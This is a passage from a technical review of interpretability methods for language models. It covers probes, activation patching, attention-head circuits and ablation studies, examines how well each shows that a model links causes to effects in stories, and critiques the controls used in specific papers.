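The study contrasts the models with people, who took about as long to read the critical sentences in both types of story, averaging 1,968 milliseconds for settings and 1,914 for traits, which wasn't a significant difference. But this test compared reading times for the two types of sentence, not how much a conflict slowed people down. The researchers didn't compare the slowdowns because the experiment wasn't designed for it and not everyone had read every combination. People could therefore be more sensitive to one type of conflict even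 though their average reading times were similar.

Looking only at the critical sentence could also miss an effect. Rizzella and O'Brien studied conflicts between what a character is doing now and what will happen to that character later. When information about the future had faded into the background, or had little support in the text, readers slowed down only at the sentence after the critical one.

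### From contradictions to causes

Noticing a contradiction is different from linking a cause to its effect, though both require connecting an earlier statement to a later event. Mary's vegetarianism is a reason not to order a cheeseburger, so recognising that her order conflicts with it doesn't explain why she ordered one.

An event can also lack a cause without contradicting anything, as with the water on Ana's floor when the freezer door was closed. A model could register that the water was unexpected without representing where it came from. Even a perfect detector of contradictions wouldn't show that the model had linked the water to the freezer in the version where the door was open.

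The probes in this study might be detecting something in the earlier passage alone, rather than a connection between the two events. Within each pair, only the earlier passage changes, while the critical sentence stays the same. If the passages that create conflicts share a feature, such as stricter or more emphatic language, a probe could learn to recognise that feature without using the sentence about the cheeseburger. The study doesn't report a text-only baseline that would test for this. Adding a second ending to each story would help. If Mary ordered a cauliflower curry in half of the stories, the vegetarian passage would fit one order and conflict with the other, so the passage alone would no longer predict the label.

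Research on human readers suggests a test that comes closer to causation. Readers usually still slow down at the cheeseburger after a story has explained the conflict away. But Richter and Singer (2017), in *Discourse updating*, describe an experiment in which this slowdown disappeared when the story said the character had given up vegetarianism on her doctor's advice. In another, readers learned that a man's shoes were buried under magazines and laundry, which suggests he is messy. Explaining that he had just moved in changed what they expected of him later, but saying only that he was usually neat did not. Steiner found that skilled readers used such explanations to revise their understanding, while less skilled readers were still slowed by the outdated information.

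Researchers could try the same comparison on language models with two corrections that share nearly all their words, where only the first gives a cause for the change. In the first, Mary stopped being a vegetarian because her doctor told her to eat meat. In the second, she stopped being a vegetarian before her doctor told her to eat meat. If the original probe labelled the cheeseburger sentence incoherent less often after the first correction than after the second, the mention of a doctor or of meat couldn't explain the difference.

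## Which parts of a model carry a link from one clause to another?

A probe can show that an earlier passage has affected the hidden states at a later sentence, but not how the information got there. To find out, researchers use activation patching, which copies some of a model's activations on one text into its run on another. They repeat this at different tokens and layers and see where it changes the output.

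### Following one word through the layers

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tests this with two texts. In the first, a linguist will see a student, and the next sentence stops after "the student will be seen by the". The second replaces the linguist with an actor. If copying one hidden state from the first text into the second changes the model's answer from "actor" to "linguist", that hidden state carried the information about who will see the student. In left-to-right models, including OLMo-2-13B, the answer changed when the state was copied at the first sentence's subject in early layers or at the last token in later layers. Attention must have moved the information from one sentence to the other somewhere between those layers.

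Researchers usually score a patch by how much of the difference between the two texts it restores. Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, use this formula:

$$\text{restoration} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{before}}}{D_{\text{other text}} - D_{\text{before}}}$$

*D* is the model's score for one answer minus its score for another. Suppose a model has to complete "The water came from the" at the end of Ana's story. Its score for "freezer" minus its score for "pipe" is 3 when the door was open and −1 when it was closed. If copying a hidden state from the open-door story into the closed-door one raises *D* to 2, the patch has restored (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)), or 75%, of the difference.

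A circuit is a set of components that together carry information from one clause to another. The components are mostly attention heads and the small networks that process each token separately within a layer.

### A changed word and an ambiguous pronoun

Yamakoshi and colleagues seem to have been the first to search directly for the components behind an implicit situation model. They used 200 pairs of Winograd sentences, named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In the pair about Paul's call to George, for example, "successful" or "available" determines who "he" is. They replaced the pronoun with a blank and compared the probabilities of the two names.

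The study also used two kinds of control. In the grammatical control, "they" tried to call George and the last word is hidden, so only "weren't" or "wasn't" shows who fills the blank. The synonym control replaces "available" with "accessible", which doesn't change the answer. Patching between synonyms had no significant effect, as expected if the method detects how a word affects the answer rather than just any change of word.

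The study tested eight fill-in-the-blank models from the BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT families. Seven of them got both sentences right in only 8.5% to 18.5% of pairs without the grammatical clue, but in 60% to 90% with it. The largest ALBERT model scored 31.5% without the clue and 88.5% with it, so the researchers focused on that model. Their main analysis covers the pairs it got right both with and without the clue, which the reported statistics imply were 58 of the 200.

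In ALBERT's early layers, swapping the hidden state of the changed word reversed the model's choice. Around layer 9 of 12, this effect began to fade and swapping the hidden states of the two names began to affect the choice. By then, some of the information had reached the blank and other parts of the sentence, such as the comma and "tried to call" in one example. In the grammatical version, the information went mostly straight from the verb to the blank.

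ALBERT has 64 attention heads and reuses the same ones in every layer. Of these, 23 had a reliable effect in at least one layer. Yamakoshi and colleagues describe the circuit as relatively small, though that is more than a third of the heads. They pick out five:

| Head | Apparent role | Where they measured it | *t* | Average effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Takes information from the changed word | Changed word, layer 6 | 4.9 | 0.64 |
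| 8 | Takes information from the changed word | Changed word, layer 10 | 6.1 | 0.80 |
| 45 | Adds it to the two names | Names, layer 8 | 6.9 | 0.91 |
| 53 | Adds it to the two names | Names, layer 11 | 7.1 | 0.93 |
| 60 | Directs the blank's attention to one name | Names, layer 11 | 8.0 | 1.05 |

The *t*-values measure how reliable each effect is. Dividing them by the square root of 58 gives the last column, which compares each effect with its variation across pairs. By the usual standards, head 11 has a medium effect and the other four heads have large ones, although selecting the heads with the clearest effects tends to exaggerate the effect sizes. The layers don't form a neat sequence, because the reported effect of head 8 on the changed word is in a later layer than that of head 45 on the names. Patching one head at a time can also miss heads that can compensate for one another's absence.

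### Is this a situation model?

The grammatical control shows that ALBERT uses partly different heads for the two kinds of clue. But the grammatical clue involves hardly any meaning, so the heads that respond only to the other kind might process word meanings in general, as Yamakoshi and colleagues point out. For example, something that "was tasty" is more likely to be a pie than a boat, whatever the rest of the sentence describes.

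One check was to choose the candidate whose input embedding was more like that of the changed word. This got both sentences right in about 16% of all pairs, and in only 9 or 10 of the 63 that ALBERT got right. The test rules out the crudest associations, but it ignores the other words in the sentence. ALBERT could have learned that the person who "tried" is usually the one who is or isn't "successful". A model could apply that schema about trying without representing Paul's call.

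A closer control would use sentences in which word meaning alone shows which noun the last word describes, such as a sentence about a pie on a boat that ends in either "tasty" or "seaworthy". If the same attention heads carried the clue in these sentences, they would not be specific to situations.

Even a perfect result on these sentences would be weak evidence about how models handle stories. The clue is usually a few words from the blank, nothing has to be remembered while other events happen, and the task is to work out who "he" is. Some pairs involve a cause. In one, Joe pays a detective because "he" has either received or delivered a report, and a reader has to know that delivering a report is a reason to be paid. But the study averages results from these pairs with results from others, such as sentences about whether a bottle or a cup is empty.

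ALBERT's attention also runs in both directions, so "available" can change the hidden states at the earlier words "Paul" and "George". This is impossible in a left-to-right model, so such a model can't use the same circuit.

### "So", "but" and "because"

Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, trace the relation between clauses more directly. A model reads "Bob is hungry" followed by a connective, and chooses between two endings given in the prompt. The right ending is that he goes to the canteen if the connective is "so", and that the canteen is closed if it is "but".

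The examples cover 13 relations from the Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of newspaper text in which linguists have labelled how clauses relate. Two relations, reason ("because") and result ("so"), are causal. Two others are kinds of contrast, three concern time, and six add or restate something, as "for example" does. For each original example, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote endings to fit five other connectives. One of the researchers checked 40 of the resulting examples and accepted them all.

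The main model was GPT-2 medium, released in 2019. Even after learning the format of the task, it chose the right ending only 46% of the time for original connectives and 58% for replacements. Further training on similar examples raised both to 80%. The circuits therefore come from a model trained for this task, and may not exist in the same form in the original GPT-2.

Miao and Kan look for important connections, each running from one component *u* to a later component *v*. Patching every connection separately would take too long, so they estimate the effect of each:

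$$\text{effect} \approx (\mathbf{z}_u^{\text{original}} - \mathbf{z}_u^{\text{changed}}) \cdot \nabla_v D$$

The difference in brackets is how much the output of *u* changes with the connective. The other factor, a gradient, is how strongly a small change in the input to *v* would affect the model's preference between the endings. Computing this product was about a thousand times faster than patching. They then ranked the connections, patched the highest-ranked ones from the original text into the changed text, and measured how much of the full model's preference for the original ending this restored.

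About 200 connections restored roughly 90% of the model's preference for the original ending, while 200 random ones restored almost nothing. However, Miao and Kan also tested a circuit for an unrelated task, in which a model has to work out that Mary gave a beer to John and not to herself. That circuit restored about 50%. Any score above zero means the model prefers the original ending on average, so a circuit with no special role in discourse was enough to reverse the choice. Only the gap between 50% and 90% is evidence of components specific to discourse relations.

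### Do causal relations have their own circuit?

The circuits for any two relations shared about 80 to 120 of their 200 most important connections. Miao and Kan also combined the larger circuits of related types, apparently by keeping the connections they had in common. In these larger circuits of 1,000 connections each, the two causal relations, "because" and "so", shared 564 connections, the two kinds of contrast shared 568, and "then" and "previously" shared 575. All 13 relations had 137 in common. The circuits for "because" and "so" are therefore no more alike than those for other related pairs, and these results give no evidence of a mechanism used only for causes.

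For most relations, a circuit found for that relation worked better than one combined from several, but for the causal relations the combined circuit did as well or better. Miao and Kan suggest that the model performed poorly on these relations, so the circuits found for them fitted the examples too closely.

The circuits transferred well to three other collections, two of which use different theories of discourse. With about 200 connections, they did nearly as well as circuits found in each collection itself. They transferred worst to chat messages from players of a board game, where 100 connections restored only 50%.

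This is good evidence that the circuits work on new text, but weaker evidence that they capture something common to rival theories, because Miao and Kan first translated the other labels into those of the Penn Treebank. Five labels from one theory, including evidence, motivation and comment, all became "reason" and received the connective "because", so the test left out any distinctions the theory makes between them.

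### Following the connective instead of the events

Yamakoshi and colleagues keep the connective the same within each pair, so it can't explain why the answer changes. In Miao and Kan's task, only the connective changes before the ending, so a circuit could succeed by matching each connective to a style of ending, without representing Bob's hunger. This is more likely because GPT-4o-mini was instructed to use negation or contrast in endings that follow words like "but". Removing the first clause and measuring how often the model still chose correctly would be a simple check, but Miao and Kan don't report one.

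A connective can also give clues to what an unfamiliar word means. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) tests what language models infer about unfamiliar things from the connectives around them. For example, if Ana drank some dax "because she was thirsty", dax is probably refreshing. Information passed from "because" to a later word may therefore be about what one clause means, rather than whether one event depended on the other.

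Bhattacharyya and Wein make the connective insufficient by itself. Their models fill a gap with "able" or "unable":

| First clause | After "so" | After "yet" |
|---|---|---|
| John studied hard | able to pass | unable to pass |
| She breaks rules | unable to join the team | able to join the team |
| She did not break rules | able to join the team | unable to join the team |

Without worked examples, Llama 3 8B scored 0.96 on this task and Mistral 7B scored 0.80, where 1 is perfect. In Llama, patching at the connective in early and middle layers changed the answer. Patching at the last token began to work around layer 15 of 32. The researchers made some pairs by negating the verb and keeping the connective, and report similar results. If the connective's hidden state carried the change in those pairs too, it must have contained information from the first clause.

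This comes closer to a link between events, but a rule about good and bad events could also explain it. Under that rule, a good event followed by "so" predicts that someone is able to do something, a bad event predicts that they are unable, and "yet" reverses both. Probes on some of Llama's attention heads distinguished positive from negative clauses very accurately, which is the information such a rule needs. A sentence like "Her flight was cancelled, so she was able to stay for the party" would break the rule, because the bad event makes the good one possible. The test set also contained only 30 sentence pairs, all of which state the relation outright, whereas Ana's story never links the door to the water with "so".

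### Traces across several sentences

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have traced how a model links a story event to its cause several sentences earlier. The closest is Prakash and colleagues' work on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which traces how the model links what one character knows to whether he can see another. Bob can observe Carla filling a container in one version of a story but not in the other, where the right answer to a question about what he believes is therefore "unknown".

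Copying the hidden states of the sentence about seeing from the first version into the second made the model answer as if Bob had the knowledge, but only up to about layer 23. Copying the hidden states of the question worked only after layer 31. Between those layers, copying either one alone failed, but copying both worked. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the sentence and the question each hold a marker for who can see whom, and that changing only one breaks the match.

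This link does connect separate sentences, and patching one place at a time would have missed part of it. But the story states outright who can see whom, and the link determines what a character believes rather than why an event happened.

Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, use longer stories but a less precise intervention. They use sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many features of which only a few are active at once, and switch off the features that are most active in story-like text. Accuracy at choosing the right ending for a four-sentence English story fell further than when they switched off the same number of random features, by an extra 9.1 percentage points in Gemma-2-2B and 6.4 in Llama-3.1-8B. On elementary science questions, switching off the selected features reduced accuracy no more than switching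 off random ones.

The features therefore matter for story completion in particular. But there were 2,529 of them in Gemma and 1,211 in Llama, and some of those most closely tied to story-like text respond to punctuation and the ends of sentences. Switching them all off at once can't show which, if any, connect a cause to its effect.

De Langis and colleagues' stories about a loud noise would be good material for tracing such a link. Changing "was washing" to "washed" makes Rob less likely to have caused the noise, and no connective links him to it. However, De Langis and colleagues tested only the models' outputs.

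### Copying between freezer stories

The two-freezer story could distinguish a causal link from the alternatives. Its four main versions use the same words, with no "because" or "so", and differ only in which freezer is full of ice and which door is open. After each version, the model completes "The water came from the".

Suppose the model gets all four right. The experimenter takes a hidden state from the story in which the white freezer is full and its door is open, and copies it into each of the other three. What happens next depends on what that hidden state carries:

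| What the copied state carries | Into: white full, grey open | Into: grey full, white open | Into: grey full, grey open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only words that all the stories share | Not the freezer | Not the freezer | Freezer |
| The white door is the open one | Freezer | Not the freezer | Not the freezer |
| The white freezer is the full one | Not the freezer | Freezer | Not the freezer |
| The ice melted, or the freezer caused the water | Freezer | Freezer | Freezer |

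The last column is the most revealing. An open freezer explains the water in both stories, but copying the hidden state could still change the model's explanation. If that state carries only the position of the open door, the model should now combine an open white door with a full grey freezer and stop attributing the water to the freezer. Researchers who patched only one pair of stories could easily mistake a fact about the door for a link to the water.

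Two explanations still fit the bottom row. To separate them, the experimenter could copy the same hidden state into a story where the freezers are in a garage across the street. If the state carries only the fact that the ice melted, the model should predict melted ice but attribute the water in the kitchen to another source. If the state carries the link itself, the model should still attribute the water to the freezers.

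The same stories could test the circuits that other researchers have found. If the connections that matter after "so" make no difference to Ana's story, they probably help the model read connectives. If they do make a difference, the experimenter would still need the table to find out what information they carry.

As with a probe, the experimenter should start with hidden states from the story itself, before the words to be completed. If copying those has no effect, the experimenter should copy states from the story and the final words together, in case the link depends on matching markers like those in the stories about Bob and Carla. If an effect appears only at the final words, that would suggest the model connects the door to the water only when it has to produce an answer, much as it seems to do with the contents of a box.

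## If a probe finds the answer, does the model use it?

A probe may find information in a language model's hidden states that doesn't affect the model's output. The information may be a by-product of other computations, or left over from an earlier layer that used it.

### Removing a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the grammatical properties that probes find in it. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions the probe used from BERT's hidden states, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until a linear probe could barely beat the majority baseline, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, which it did about 94% of the time before any removal. For comparison, they also removed the same number of random directions.

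| Property | Probe accuracy | Majority baseline | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

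Probes found phrase boundaries in BERT's representations far more often than chance, but removing that information didn't hurt BERT's predictions. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt predictions.

In this version, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so the prediction required little grammar. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Both drops were slightly larger than those from removing random directions. But they removed this information after the last layer, when BERT only had to turn a finished hidden state into a word. Removing it from the middle layers did more harm, though still not much. The experiment shows that BERT makes little use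 of phrase boundaries at the final step, but it may have used them earlier.

### Causal questions that contradict common sense

In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (May 2026), Ding and Zhang looked for a similar gap in causal reasoning, though they didn't use stories. Each prompt gives some evidence about what causes what, then asks a yes-or-no question. The main test has 80 items from the CLadder benchmark in which the evidence contradicts common sense, for example by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained linear probes on items that agree with common sense, then applied the probes to these 80 without retraining.

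The table gives the results for nine models. The last column comes from a separate analysis, in which some of the answer accuracies differed by up to 2.5 points.

| Model | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of yes-or-no answers | Share of answers that were "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 96.9% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 99.4% | 47.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.8% | 46.3% | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.4% | 50.0% | 70.0% |
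| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.4% | 52.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 99.4% | 48.7% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.1% | 48.7% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 97.5% | 47.5% | 100% |

Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the answer supported by the evidence but rely on common sense instead when they reply. This gap is much larger than the similar one between probe results and coherence ratings for stories like Mary's.

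The answers don't fit that explanation well. A model that always followed common sense would score 0% on these questions, not about 50%. Two of the models answered "yes" to every question, and two more answered "yes" at least 92% of the time. Since "yes" was correct for 47.5% of the questions, answering "yes" nearly every time gives a score near 50%. Qwen2.5 7B also got only 53.7% right when the evidence agreed with common sense, so it was struggling with the questions in general.

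### Did the probe find the answer?

A model with half a billion parameters is very small by 2026 standards. If a linear probe on its hidden states is 96.9% accurate, either causal direction is surprisingly easy to encode or the probe is using a simpler cue.

The probe's 99.4% accuracy seems to come from a test of 160 questions, while the models' own answers come from only 80. A single mistake on 80 questions would lower the score to 98.75%, while one mistake in 160 gives 99.4%. Ding and Zhang describe training their probe on 80 questions about whether a cause leads to an effect and 80 with the cause and effect swapped, and its test set seems to have the same structure.

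The two scores also seem to be based on different answer keys. "Yes" is correct for 47.5% of the 80 items in the main comparison. In a later experiment, which Ding and Zhang say uses the same 80 items, "yes" is always correct. Most likely, the models are scored against the benchmark's own answers, while the probe only has to tell a forward question from a reversed one. If so, the 50-point gap is between scores on two different tasks.

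A probe could tell forward from reversed questions without any causal information if, for instance, the evidence usually mentions the cause first and a reversed question mentions it second. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label is "partly confounded with question format." Other results in the paper also suggest a dependence on format:

- In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which has 28 layers, a probe on the commonsense questions was already 98.8% accurate at layer 4.
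- Probes trained on one wording of the question averaged only 67.2% on four others, and some did no better than chance.
- The control with random labels gave each question and its reversed version the same label. This can reveal a probe that memorises topics, but not one that recognises the order of a question.

The best evidence on the other side comes from a second benchmark, which uses made-up words. A probe trained on CLadder was 84% to 91% accurate on this benchmark at layer 24, so the probe wasn't relying on particular words. But at layer 16 it was only 51% to 61% accurate, and the researchers chose layer 24 after seeing these results.

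### Harder controls

Ding and Zhang also wrote controls in which the wording is less helpful. In some, one thing directly causes another. In others, the two share a common cause or merely occur together, or the text uses the word "cause" when the stated evidence contradicts it. Two more sets give direct-cause and common-cause cases the same observed statistics, so only information about an intervention can distinguish them. Ding and Zhang consider these controls better support for their claim than the main comparison.

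On Qwen2.5 14B, the probe and the model both got every question right in all six sets of 24 questions, so there was no gap between what the probe found and what the model answered. The model answered "yes" to every question about a direct cause and "no" to all the others.

The probe's perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because the probe used the hidden state after the model's last layer, from which the model produces its answer. When the model is always right, the probe could succeed just by detecting the "yes" or "no" the model is about to output.

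One variation produced a gap in the opposite direction. When the researchers left both matched sets out of the probe's training, its accuracy on the direct causes in those sets fell to two out of 24 (8.3%), while the model still answered all 24 correctly. Evidently the model could answer these without whatever the probe had learned from the other sets.

Changing the answer format, which doesn't require a probe, gives better evidence that a model can have information and not express it. On items that contradict common sense, Qwen2.5 7B was only 26.3% accurate when asked directly whether one thing caused the other, but 98.8% accurate when asked to choose between an arrow from cause to effect and one from effect to cause. The correct arrow seems always to have been option A, so a preference for A could have helped. But when the options were "yes" and "no", the model chose A less than half the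 time, although A was correct there too.

### What the interventions changed

Ding and Zhang intervened on the last layer of Qwen2.5 7B in three ways. One was to remove the direction that separates forward from reversed questions, which cut the difference between the model's predictions by 96.3%.

This result is close to guaranteed. The researchers chose the direction because it captured the difference between the paired hidden states, and only the output step comes after the last layer, so making the hidden states more alike there should make the predictions more alike. They also tried LEACE, which erases whatever a linear probe could use to predict the label, and it reduced the difference in predictions by only 21.6%. Most of that difference therefore seems to come from information the probe doesn't use.

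Next, Ding and Zhang changed only the hidden state's value along this direction. Even a large change moved accuracy by no more than 2.5 points. With 80 questions, they consider any difference under about ten points too small to interpret, so a modest effect remains possible.

Finally, they took 42 questions the model had answered incorrectly and replaced the whole hidden state at the last token with one from a commonsense question it had answered correctly. This corrected 24 of the answers (57.1%), compared with 13 (31.0%) when the replacement came from a random question.

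The correction doesn't show that the model used an answer it already had. Replacing the last token's hidden state after the last layer makes the model give whatever answer it would have given to the other question. The replacement "corrected" 24 answers because in those cases the two questions happened to have the same right answer. To test for a hidden answer, the researchers would have to intervene earlier, while the model still has computation left to do.

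### Information that a model uses in part

Other studies distinguish more convincingly between what a probe reads and what drives the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that predicts whether a statement is true, using a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden states into features, then ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and again by how strongly small changes to them affected the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance would produce fewer than one.

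Ablating 16 features that ranked highly for both the probe and the model's answer changed 13% of the model's answers. Ablating 16 features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and ablating random ones changed 1%. On data not used for the rankings, the difference between the shared and probe-only features was smaller (12.2% compared with 8.5%). Some difference is expected because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer. But the results suggest that a probe can combine information the model relies on with information the model mostly doesn't use.

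In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) studied Minerva-7B, a model trained largely on Italian and English. They found 25 cases in which the model repeated a falsehood from the prompt although the correct word ranked highly in its intermediate layers. Removing the direction for the false word restored the correct answer in 11 of these cases, but removing the direction of a probe that distinguishes true from false premises did not restore it in any.

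That comparison is somewhat unfair. The probe was 77% accurate at layer 10, but the researchers removed its directions from layers 19 to 29, where it was only about 61% accurate. The model could have used the information before layer 19.

The gap between what a probe can find and what the model uses also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear methods could recover which category a concept belongs to in all four models tested. The directions these methods found also influenced word predictions fairly strongly in two Llama models, but often only weakly in Qwen3 14B.

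### Switching off the features of stories

Liu and colleagues are among the few who have run ablation experiments on stories. They studied narrativity, or how much a text reads like a narrative, and rated it from 1 to 5 based on the text's characters, its sequence of events and how vividly it creates a world. They ran 13,530 passages, ranging from fables to legal texts, through GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, then selected every component whose average activity correlated with the ratings at 0.5 or higher.

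Switching off the selected sparse autoencoder features made texts harder for the models to predict, especially the most narrative ones. Switching off random features did not produce this pattern. The table gives the effect, in percentage points, on three tests for the two larger models.

| Test | Gemma: accuracy before | Gemma: selected features off | Gemma: random features off | Llama: accuracy before | Llama: selected features off | Llama: random features off |
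|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the ending of an English story | 82.7% | −11.6 | −2.6 | 85.0% | −7.1 | −0.7 |
| Questions about personal blog stories | 42.6% | −6.2 | −3.4 | 81.2% | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Elementary science questions | 69.4% | −0.5 | −3.1 | 86.9% | −0.5 | −0.2 |

The large effect on story endings may come partly from the format. That test compared the probabilities of whole endings, so features that help a model predict story-like prose would matter. On the blog and science questions, the model only had to choose a letter, so the blog questions are a better comparison with the science questions than the story endings are. They are also closer to bridging inferences, because many ask about unstated causes and effects. On the blog questions, removing the selected features lowered the score by only 2.8 points more than removing random ones in Gemma, and 1.6 points more in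 Llama.

Random features are also a lenient comparison, because Liu and colleagues matched the number of features but not how much each one contributed. Features chosen because they respond to stories will be much more active than random ones when the model reads a story.

Several findings suggest that the components mainly track style. A Gemma feature that responds to punctuation had a correlation of 0.86 with narrativity. Correlations were also weaker within a single genre, typically 0.19 to 0.29 for the selected neurons and features. Part of that drop is statistical, since fables are all highly narrative and vary little in narrativity. But the drop also means that much of the original correlation came from differences between genres.

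In Llama, the selected features also did no more harm than random ones when the same stories were in Russian, Chinese or Hindi, although translation doesn't change what happens in them. In Gemma, the selected features did harm in English and all three translations, so they may be less tied to English.

The models' stories changed in a similar way. When the researchers switched off the features most associated with characters and asked Llama for a story about repairing a bicycle, the story began, "Repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience." Switching off these features, like steering OLMo towards social events, changes the kind of text the model writes, but it doesn't show that the features represent who did what in a particular story.

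Minimal pairs would make this a test of event structure, because Ana's story is equally narrative whether she leaves the freezer open or closed. If switching off the features reduced the door's effect on the probability of "water" more than switching off other, equally active features did, the features would have some role in linking the events.

### How reliable is an intervention?

An intervention meant to remove the state of the freezer door from a hidden state might leave some of that information behind, or it might also damage information about the ice. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both problems with a second set of probes, trained separately from those used for the intervention.

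They tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where the verb has to agree with "boy" and not "keys". Completeness measures how fully an intervention changes or removes the number of the subject. Their other measure is how little it affects the number of the nearby noun. They call this selectivity, but it isn't the difference in accuracy that Hewitt and Liang gave the same name. Both run from 0 to 1, and reliability combines them:

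$$\text{reliability} = \frac{2 \times \text{completeness} \times \text{selectivity}}{\text{completeness} + \text{selectivity}}$$

The table gives results for four of the six methods at BERT's last layer.

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switches singular and plural along linear directions | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switches singular and plural using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
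| INLP | Removes the linear directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the linear directions | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Elazar and colleagues used INLP, so its low completeness is a reason for caution about their results. AlterRep uses the same classifiers but replaces the property with its opposite instead of removing it, and this worked much better. Canby and colleagues suggest that changing "boy" to "boys" produces a hidden state that a real sentence could have, whereas no English sentence has a subject without number. The second set of probes were not trained on such a state, so their readings may also be less trustworthy there.

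For stories, this favours changing a door's state from open to closed over trying to erase it. The right method also depends on the layer. In BERT, nonlinear methods were the most reliable up to layer 9 and AlterRep after that, but no method was reliable everywhere. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, though again on grammar rather than stories.

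Comparing a method with the removal of random directions can expose side effects. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that removing random directions did more damage than INLP in two of three cases, so an experimenter couldn't attribute INLP's damage in those cases to the loss of the property. Two methods that are more precise, including LEACE, avoided this problem.

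Removing a record that the model uses may not change its answer, because the model may have a backup. If it has two records that the freezer door is open, for example, the second can make up for the loss of the first. When researchers switch off one layer of attention heads, a later layer may take over its function, which *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes as self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that self-repair occurs in several models but is imperfect and noisy.

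*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some of this apparent repair isn't a response to damage. In the intact model, certain heads already counteract others, and they do so less when there is less to counteract. Under either explanation, removing a component can change the output by less than that component had contributed. Similarly, when Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered it with accuracy only about 6 to 13 points lower than usual.

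### Combining the evidence

The table shows what a researcher could conclude from each combination of results. Here, a probe succeeds if it beats a text-only baseline, and an intervention succeeds if it changes the output in the predicted direction by more than a comparable random change does.

| Probe | Intervention | Model's answers | What the results support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Changes the output | Right | The model represents the property and uses it on these texts. This is evidence of a causal link only if the property itself depends on one. |
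| Succeeds | Changes the output | Wrong | The model uses the property, but something else, such as general knowledge, may outweigh it. |
| Succeeds | No effect | Right | The property is present, but the model may rely on another copy of it or on a shortcut. |
| Succeeds | No effect | Wrong | The property is present, with no evidence that the model uses it at this point. |
| Fails | Changes the output | Right | The hidden state carries something the model uses, perhaps in a form that the probe can't read. |
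| Fails | Changes the output | Wrong | The hidden state affects the answer, but what it carries is unclear. |
| Fails | No effect | Right | The model may use information at other tokens or layers, or a shortcut. |
| Fails | No effect | Wrong | There is no evidence that the model represents the property, but these tests can't rule it out. |
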